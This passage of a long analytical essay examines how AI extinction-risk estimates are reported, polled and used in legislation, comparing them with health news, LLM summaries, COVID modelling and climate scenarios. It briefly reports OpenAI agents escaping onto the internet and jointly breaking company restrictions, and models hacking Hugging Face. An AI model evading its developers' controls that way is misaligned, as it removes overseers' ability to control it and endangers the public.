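Axios underrates the public when it explains the reaction to the post as a problem of translation. It says researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect", in which 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while everyone else hears a safety alarm. But Hubinger wrote that he "earnestly" believed AI could kill everyone and that his company had no plan to align superintelligence, so people who heard an alarm understood him well enough. They were mistaken only if they took his 10% for something like an engineer's measured failure rate.

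Jake Gold, a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a percentage from an "alignment science lead" implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, whereas no one has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold advises AI researchers to explain the danger and leave out the number.

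Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no number in his reply to Hubinger. He wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction," and said that AI could go badly in a number of ways. Zeteo then listed him among nine experts "Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". Leaving out the number avoided false precision, but an editor still added an event and a deadline.

Gold was building on *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026). As a student, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill told a room full of people working on term papers that a computer virus was spreading to their machines. He was horrified when they panicked and he couldn't calm them down. The story shows how quickly a technical warning can frighten people who can't check it. Unlike Hubinger, who seems to believe his own warning, Cantrill knew his was false.

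Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the number gets its authority from the person who gives it, that averaging many such guesses produces another guess, and that the subject distracts from harm AI is already doing. She points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including scams and a self-driving car that struck a child. She is right that Hubinger measured nothing. But the survey passage she quotes shows only that experts often forecast badly, not that they guess no better than anyone else, as she claims. She also made an error about 2030, misreporting the date attached to the estimate.

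Harford says some such forecasts make conversation, some attract attention or build a reputation, and a few help people decide what to do. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about what form it would take. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have missed the laptops and game consoles that mattered to the business. Similarly, Hubinger didn't explain how AI would kill everyone, so a government can't tell from his percentage what to prevent. The percentage does bear on how much effort prevention deserves, since a one in ten risk would justify far more than a one in a million risk.

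Marcus considers Coxon and Hubinger good witnesses to what people at AI companies believe, but he doesn't think working there makes them experts on whether a superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Reporters therefore have good support for writing that a senior safety researcher puts the risk above 10%, but they would need a separate argument to write that the risk is above 10%.

Zeteo asked the employees who agreed with Coxon, "what took you all so long?", and wondered whether it wasn't Hubinger's job to produce an alignment plan. The computer scientist and writer Newport treated the posts as a threat from the company in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, although Hubinger had given the estimate as his own.

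Sceptics suspected marketing, with Anthropic's stock market listing only weeks away. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answer doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked there. State of AI makes a better argument in his case, which is that banks preparing a listing don't want a senior employee announcing that the company has no plan for its most serious risk.

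### The polls that followed

A week after the posts, Politico published a poll of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted online from 13 to 15 September. The poll found that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Together these make 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds up to "about two-thirds". About half of respondents thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

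In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles cites both polls and concludes that the September week "did move the numbers".

The two polls can't show that, because they asked different questions and offered different answers. Someone who agreed with Hubinger and put the risk at 12% might well call it "moderate" or "significant" in the Politico poll, yet not call the destruction of humanity "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll. That person would count toward the 63% but not the 53%, without having changed their mind. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a ten-point gap with samples this large, but the different wording could.

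Even with identical questions, the two polls couldn't isolate the effect of one post. In the eleven months between them, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand AI workers signed a letter asking for help to slow development, and OpenAI's leaders gave their own warnings. Concern was also already growing. SmarterArticles itself cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026.

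CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Harming people includes far more than destroying humanity, so this result can't be added to the series either. A pollster could have measured the effect of Hubinger's post by showing it to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone the same question.

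## Probabilities in testimony, speeches and policy documents

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, argues for new laws partly on the grounds that AI threatens human survival. In March 2026 he put Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk into a bill, but in later speeches and documents he relied mainly on warnings without percentages. This avoids misquoting a forecast, but other senators can't learn from such warnings how much a new law would reduce the danger.

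| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Probability of catastrophe | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Data centre bill | 10–20% (Hinton) | none |
| 22 June | Senate speech | none | – |
| 3 September | Announcement of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | none | – |
| 16 September | Private briefing for senators | not public | – |
| 2 December | Senate speech | none in the passages the press quoted | – |

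### Hinton's estimate in a Senate bill

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the building of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and energy costs. The bill opens with findings meant to justify it, one of which quotes Hinton as giving AI a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity.

The bill carefully attributes the 10% to 20% risk estimate to Hinton, so by passing it Congress would find only that he said this, not that the estimate is correct. But the finding omits the date of his remark and the period it covers. Hinton has used the same range both with a 30-year horizon and with no time limit, so a senator can't tell from the bill how soon he thinks the danger might arrive.

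Several predictions about jobs in the same list include time frames. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs covers "the next 1 to 5 years", and one by the head of Microsoft AI covers 12 to 18 months. The drafters evidently had no objection to including time frames. Perhaps Hinton's original sentence didn't contain one, so a word-for-word copy wouldn't either.

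The findings introduce all these remarks as warnings about "unchecked" AI, so a reader could think Hinton's figure applies only to unchecked AI. Only his 2023 figure was clearly conditional in this way, so his estimate for unchecked AI would presumably be higher than 10–20%.

The bill has a second list, of experts and company heads who have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses". It includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei's support for trying to slow down also depended on other countries doing the same. The introduction to the list leaves out these conditions, but the entries include them.

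### Warnings without percentages

In his June speech, Sanders included AI's "existential threat to humanity" among the things that "all of the experts" say, according to the Congressional Record (2026). But in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of those who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence gave an extremely bad outcome no chance. Sanders later more cautiously described Hinton and "many other experts" as worried that AI could escape human control. He gave exact poll results for public opposition to data centres, but no figure for how likely a catastrophe is.

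On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, makes the case without a probability. It describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and it quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind. Reporters can check such claims, but they can't check a p(doom). The incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but readers still have to judge how likely such failures are to end in extinction.

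The bill's definitions depend on what AI systems can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This makes sense in a criminal law, because a court can hear evidence about a system's abilities but could hardly rule on whether the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%.

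The bill also covers features that "could lead to" superintelligence, which Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects to. The phrase sets no minimum probability, so what the bill bans depends largely on its list of six such features. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models can already automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing AI.

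Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the OpenAI agents. Stan (2026) reported beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak. A week before the briefing, Hinton had told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", and in 2024 he had said his own impression was above 50%. Because the briefing was private, the public can't check whether he gave senators either figure, or how he explained it.

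In December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to bring the superintelligence bill back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) previewed Sanders's speech from his prepared remarks. According to Curi, he cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on human extinction, and Amodei, Elon Musk, Paul Christiano and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on losing control of AI. This separates two events that Semafor's September headline had merged, but a list of names leaves out the conditions attached to their claims. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes Wang as finding it hard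 to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI with no limits on the process. Wang's remark isn't a prediction about AI under the kind of limits Sanders wants.

In the speech, Sanders called extinction "a real possibility", admitted that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced, and said he "would rather be safe than sorry". A person could accept this argument whether they put the probability at 2% or at 20%, but they would also have to assume that the ban would make people safer and that the added safety is worth what people would give up. Sanders compared AI to a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. In those cases the harm has already happened and inspectors know how to stop it, so the comparison makes both assumptions seem easier to justify than they are.

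### The same number with different labels

When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%. Khan's figure was also three times the median in AI Impacts' surveys.

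Narayanan and Kapoor think this is typical of how such numbers reach governments. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which officials then turn back into vague feelings. Khan's case supports them, since "15%" alone would not have told anyone that she meant it as good news. But if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned how much risk she considered compatible with optimism.

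The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs with the backing of about 30 governments, describe how people might lose control of AI and report that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. They do not combine the experts' views into one probability. This gives ministers a more accurate picture than claims about what "all of the experts" think.

### What a policy decision needs

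A legislator deciding whether to pass a law needs to compare the probability of catastrophe with the law, P(catastrophe | policy), to the probability without it, P(catastrophe | no policy). A single overall probability doesn't provide this comparison. In an invented example, Congress is considering a licensing law for AI companies. Three advisers each think the law has a 50% chance of passing, and each puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 10%.

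| Adviser | Risk with the law | Risk without the law | Overall risk | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 18% | 10% | 16 points lower |
| Ben | 9% | 11% | 10% | 2 points lower |
| Carla | 12% | 8% | 10% | 4 points higher |

Ana's overall figure is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%, and Ben's and Carla's are calculated the same way. Ana has a strong reason to support the law, while Ben's view will depend on what it costs. Carla opposes it, perhaps because she expects it to drive research to countries with weaker rules. A senator who hears only that all three advisers say 10% will think they agree.

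An overall figure can be especially misleading when the forecaster expects strong safeguards. Suppose another adviser is 90% sure the law will pass, and puts the risk at 1% with it and 30% without it:

P(catastrophe) = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

A senator might decide that 3.9% is too low to justify the law and help to defeat it. The risk would then be 30% by the adviser's own estimate, because the 3.9% was low only because the adviser expected the law to pass.

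A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point about asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid on course for Earth, the chance of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to prepare to deflect one.

Even the two conditional probabilities can mislead if governments tend to act when the danger is greatest. AI turns out to be hard to control in half of these 100 imagined futures, and Congress usually passes the law in that half because it sees warning signs.

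| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 40 futures, 8 catastrophes | 10 futures, 4 catastrophes |
| AI is easy to control | 10 futures, none | 40 futures, none |
| Total | 50 futures, 8 catastrophes | 50 futures, 4 catastrophes |

The law halves the risk of catastrophe wherever AI is hard to control, from 40% to 20%. If Congress passed it in all 100 futures, there would be 10 catastrophes, and if it never did, there would be 20. Yet the law appears to double the risk, because the probability of catastrophe is 16% given that it passes and 8% given that it fails. A legislator therefore needs to ask what would happen if Congress passed the law and everything else stayed the same, rather than how likely catastrophe is in worlds where the law exists.

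The commenter doubts that anyone can answer even the better question for AI. Climate researchers can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but there is no clear picture of a world without AI precautions, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway to meet customers' demand for products that follow instructions. Christiano had the same doubt when he estimated the risk of an AI takeover if nobody tried to prevent one.

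Probabilities can be useful here, contrary to the commenter's conclusion. A senator can compare the proposed law with a rival bill, or with what companies and regulators would otherwise do, without having to imagine a world with no precautions. That comparison has a clear meaning, though the estimates may still be poor.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI forecasts may be useful to researchers and private companies. They object to governments using probabilities of extinction to justify policies, particularly burdensome ones such as restricting the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike a person who gives odds on a horse race, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't give one if the forecaster has no good basis for the number. They consider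 three ways a forecaster might try to convince a sceptic.

An inductive estimate is based on past cases. An insurer can predict a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, though the estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which records it chooses. Political events are harder to classify, but Philip Tetlock has argued that even Greece leaving the euro could be compared with failed negotiations or countries withdrawing from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps answer the main questions, which are whether people will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

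A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and politics. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain's, but these estimates don't help predict whether people could control it.

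That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that these are unreliable is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and spent months trying to persuade each other.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
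|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Their written explanations contained stories about what AI might do, but no quantitative models of how it could end in disaster. These figures are from 2022, and the same people might give different ones today, but they show how far apart well-informed people could remain after months of discussion.

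The organisers couldn't reward accurate forecasts of extinction, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future forecasters could score well by staying close to the published medians. Their estimates might then converge without any new evidence, and a policymaker could mistake this for growing agreement about the risk.

### Can a track record help?

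A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might ask to be trusted because of past success. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from past scores whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%.

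Let ε be that minimum, 0.01. G is wrong about only a fraction ε of events. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, the gap between their average scores is roughly ε on those events, and therefore about ε² over all events. Chance makes the average of N scores vary by about √(0.1/N), which must be well below ε² for F's advantage to be visible. This requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it requires 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

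The calculation is sound for that test, but the test is a bad way to look for this mistake. Only about one question in a hundred concerns a rare event, so luck on the other 99 hides the difference. Asking G only about rare events would work much better. Suppose G gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of that would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions are enough to cast serious doubt on G.

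Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call such overestimates "empirically undetectable". Their better argument is the lack of comparable cases, which also limits what superforecasters' records can show.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number towards the top of their range. But a high number can be correct. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report the average, about 5%, even though that looks pessimistic on a scale of orders of magnitude.

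### The case for stating a number anyway

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, defended probabilities for one-off events in a 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He makes the usual point that numbers are clearer than words, and adds that some forecasters have done well on political events that had never happened before. He also argues that a probability isn't meant to show how much evidence is behind it. A person can give heads a 50% chance because they have tested a coin and found it fair, or because they know it is biased but not in which direction.

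Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about probabilities in principle. They reply that they object only to using these particular estimates in policy, and for practical reasons. The coin example supports both sides. It shows that a person can sensibly state a probability with little evidence, but also that a government that receives only the number can't tell whether it rests on a body of research or a guess.

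Another reader makes a stronger objection in a comment under the essay, that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. This means that catastrophe is more probable with restrictions than without them, and they claim it after arguing that nobody can estimate such risks reliably. They might have good qualitative reasons, which they promise to give in a later essay. But people who favour restrictions can offer qualitative reasons too, so the unreliability of p(doom) doesn't show which side is right.

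Narayanan and Kapoor discuss several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that AI safety work attracts people who are already worried. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers. That is a defensible principle about who should have to make the case for a law, but a minister who treats it as evidence that the risk is low has misunderstood the argument.

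The Cosmos Institute, which also wants to drop p(doom), points out that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, begin with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and set thresholds of observable harm for doing more. This is good advice when estimates are poor. It works less well for decisions that can't wait for observable harm, and people who fear a sudden loss of control think AI will present that kind of decision. Even a pandemic budget reflects a rough judgement about how likely and how bad a pandemic would be.

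Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing when they object to using a single figure to justify a policy. If Hinton's 10–20% were the only reason for a moratorium on data centres, a company that lost money could fairly ask why it should bear the cost of his gut feeling. They are also right that expected-value calculations make the problem worse. In a world of eight billion people, reducing the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives on average. Forecasters disagree by much more than a tenth of a point, yet a reduction that small could appear to justify almost any expense.

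They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The commenter who wrote that uncertainty cuts both ways accepts this but asks whether the same policies would still help if the risk were high. A measure that costs little and does some good if the risk is 0.01% could be badly inadequate if it is 10%, and a government that doesn't know which figure is closer has reason to plan for both.

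## How caveats are lost in reports on health, epidemics and climate

Reports of AI estimates clearly do leave out conditions and time limits, but nobody has measured how often by comparing a representative sample of reports with their originals. Researchers have made that comparison for health news, and others have run experiments on how people pass on information about a risk. Two famous forecasts, one about COVID-19 and one about the climate, also lost their conditions, and enough time has passed to see how people judged them afterwards.

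### Passing on a risk in conversation

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a common but controversial antibacterial chemical, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

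The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the recorded conversations. In the chain they describe most closely, the first person mentioned 30 of them. Only 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven new ones, which accounted for two of the five pieces of information in the final message.

Across all the chains, the most information was lost in the first two steps. After that, each piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing every time someone passed the message on. At that rate, a caveat would have about a one in three chance of surviving five more retellings (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The researchers found no kind of information that was more fragile than the rest, but their categories were side effects, personal anecdotes, places where triclosan is found and "others". Conditions and caveats had no separate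 category, so the experiment can't show whether people forget them faster than other facts.

Negative statements about triclosan lasted better than positive ones. By the tenth conversation, according to the researchers' fitted curves, the number of negative sentences had fallen to about 24% of the original and the number of positive ones to about 11%. Speakers who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and add alarming ones, and those who were less worried tended to do the opposite. This link was weak (a correlation of 0.25), and people gave their opinions in a questionnaire after their conversations, which could already have changed their minds.

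Listeners' opinions did move towards the tone of the message they received. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple formula, in which opinions run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely dangerous) and the tone is the negative share of all positive and negative statements:

new opinion = old opinion + 0.45 × (tone of message − old opinion)

Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58, then pass on a message that fits the new opinion. In computer simulations of this process, a perfectly balanced message became alarming when everyone in the chain was worried at the start, and after enough retellings the message had no effect on what they believed.

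Some AI estimates also became more alarming when retold, as Christiano's 50% did when it was listed as a risk of extinction. But the people in the experiment spoke from memory, whereas journalists can copy a sentence from X, and many copied Hubinger's word for word, so the experiment is a better guide to how estimates change in conversations and on podcasts than in news articles. It also gives no reason to expect that retelling always makes an estimate more alarming, because sceptics would probably make the same estimate less alarming.

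### From press release to news story

Journalists who cover health research often work from a university's press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and 668 resulting news stories. The study counted a statement in a release or news story as exaggerated if it claimed more than the journal article did.

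| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans from other research, such as animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that readers might blame on journalists was already in the press release. The study can't prove that the release caused the exaggeration in the news, since a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to reporters.

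The result in the middle row is also easy to misread. Exaggerated causal claims were 4.5 times as common in the news when the release contained one (81% against 18%), but the paper's main figure for the difference is an odds ratio of 20. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they were 81 to 19 when the release contained an exaggerated claim and 18 to 82 when it didn't. A reader who takes the odds ratio to mean "20 times as likely" greatly overstates the difference.

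Press releases that exaggerated made the news about seven percentage points more often in each category. That difference could be due to chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a gain of 20 points.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether better press releases would produce better news. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which edits each would get. One kind of edit matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" if a study had found only a correlation. The other added a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. For most studies this sentence was a caveat, such as that the research could not show that wine caused cancer. Some releases got both edits, and some got only a harmless change of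 wording.

In the randomised comparison, 15% of news stories about releases chosen for the added sentence included such a statement, compared with 10% of the other stories, a difference that chance could explain. But press offices rejected about four in ten of the suggested sentences, and some releases in the other groups already had one, so the groups differed less than the researchers had planned.

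They therefore also compared stories according to what the release contained. When the release had a statement about cause and effect, 20% of stories included one and 80% left it out. When the release had none, fewer than 1% of stories included one. This comparison isn't randomised, but journalists almost never added such a statement themselves, so those that appeared in stories probably came from the releases.

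Caution in a press release had more effect on news stories when it was part of the main claim. For studies that had found only correlations, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim if the release did, and 34% if it did not. That is a difference of 30 percentage points, compared with about 19 for a separate caveat. Neither softening the claim nor adding a caveat measurably reduced coverage.

The first of these results probably applies to AI, because AI reporters also work from a written text. Those who quoted Christiano's warning about superintelligence kept its "if", which was in the sentence they wanted, but few repeated the medians that the AI 2027 team had put in a separate blog post. The result about coverage is harder to apply to AI. A cautious headline about wine competes with other routine health stories, whereas Hubinger's post spread partly because it was so blunt. A version with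 three qualifications might well have reached fewer people.

### Summaries by language models

Readers and reporters also use chatbots to summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened a claim by dropping a limit on whom it covers, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

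For example, an abstract on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, reported that a weekly dose controlled blood sugar better than a placebo "through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the dose, comparison and time period. Dropping the 26 weeks is the same mistake as quoting a risk of extinction without the period it covers.

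The newer models in the study summarised 100 medical abstracts. The table shows the share of summaries that introduced a broader claim, first after a simple request for a summary and then after one that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
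| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Three of the four models that received both requests did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

They also compared three models' summaries with those of experts who summarise medical articles for doctors, and concluded that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That figure is another odds ratio (4.85), so their wording overstates the difference. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad generalisation (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' share.

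The study's standard was strict enough that changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counted as an overgeneralisation, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. The tests also ended in March 2025, and companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are today. The study is a good reason to check whether an AI summary has kept a forecast's condition and date, but it doesn't show how often summaries drop them, because none of the texts it tested was a forecast.

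### Imperial College's 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. It estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour".

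They simulated a population whose members met at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. If each infected person initially infected 2.4 others, 81% of the population would eventually catch the virus. The team assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die. For Britain's 65 million people, that gives roughly 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 470,000 deaths, close to the full model's result.

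The same report contains much lower figures for other assumptions.

| Assumption | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: sick people and their households stay at home, and over-70s avoid contact | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: the whole population reduces contact whenever cases rise, along with other measures | 8,700 to 98,000 over two years |

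A week after the report came out, the British government ordered a lockdown. Far fewer than 510,000 people died, and critics later called the figure a failed prediction. But 510,000 was the estimate for a country that did nothing. The team had called that scenario unlikely from the start and had recommended suppression.

Parts of the condition began to be dropped within weeks. CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, introduces the no-controls results with "In the absence of control measures". This keeps the assumption that the government imposes no controls, but omits the word "unlikely" and the assumption that people don't change their behaviour on their own. The second assumption matters because people who hear that hospitals are filling up will avoid crowds without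 an order. Report 9 considered this "highly likely", so its figure of 510,000 deaths was not an estimate of what would happen if Britain went without a lockdown.

Supporters of lockdown can make the same mistake. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* describes a later study that compared actual deaths with the number a model predicted without interventions. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports the result as a statement that lockdown "saved around 3.1 million lives", including 470,000 in the UK by early May. This drops "may have" and credits lockdown with the effect of every measure. If the model also assumed that nobody would become more careful without interventions, people's own caution saved some of those lives. The figure also can't show that Report 9 was right, because it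 too depends on a model's estimate of deaths without interventions.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate researchers can't predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they calculate the warming for several possible futures. RCP8.5, which dates from 2011, was the highest of four such scenarios and led to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100. In it, emissions triple by then and coal use grows fivefold.

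RCP8.5 was one of many "baseline" scenarios, which assume that governments make no further effort to limit climate change. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its designers chose it to represent the top of the range of these scenarios, around the 90th percentile. It therefore also assumed that fossil fuel use would grow about as fast as anyone thought possible. Many people forgot this second assumption and treated a worst case as the expected result of doing nothing.

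The mistake was common among scientists. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reefs, calls RCP8.5 the "business-as-usual" scenario. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korea, describes it as what happens if current emissions continue, although emissions triple in the scenario. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy researchers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

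In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that researchers should stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome, since clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that the scenario was so useful for studying risk that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it". They said that total emissions since 2005 had closely matched it and that current policies were consistent with it until about 2050. They expected the pandemic to cut the total by less than 1%, which would hardly affect the match.

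RCP8.5 did match 15 years of emissions, but that is weak evidence for a scenario whose most extreme features come decades later. As a worst case, the scenario could still be useful, as Schwalm's group argued, even if it is as unlikely as Hausfather and Peters argued. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* later put the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, well below 1%.

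In April 2026 the researchers who design the scenarios wrote that emissions this high "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Trump responded by saying the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) points out that the committee had made no such admission. The researchers were describing how the world has changed since 2011, and RCP8.5 was not a forecast.

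Crediting climate action with the whole difference between RCP8.5 and the present outlook would be just as wrong. Hausfather and colleagues put that difference at about 1.7°C. The average baseline scenario led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and current policies lead to about 2.8°C, so they attribute about 0.7°C to real progress. The remaining 1°C was never likely to happen. They stress that nobody can know exactly where the world was heading, and some of the progress would have come from cheaper technology even without the Paris Agreement.

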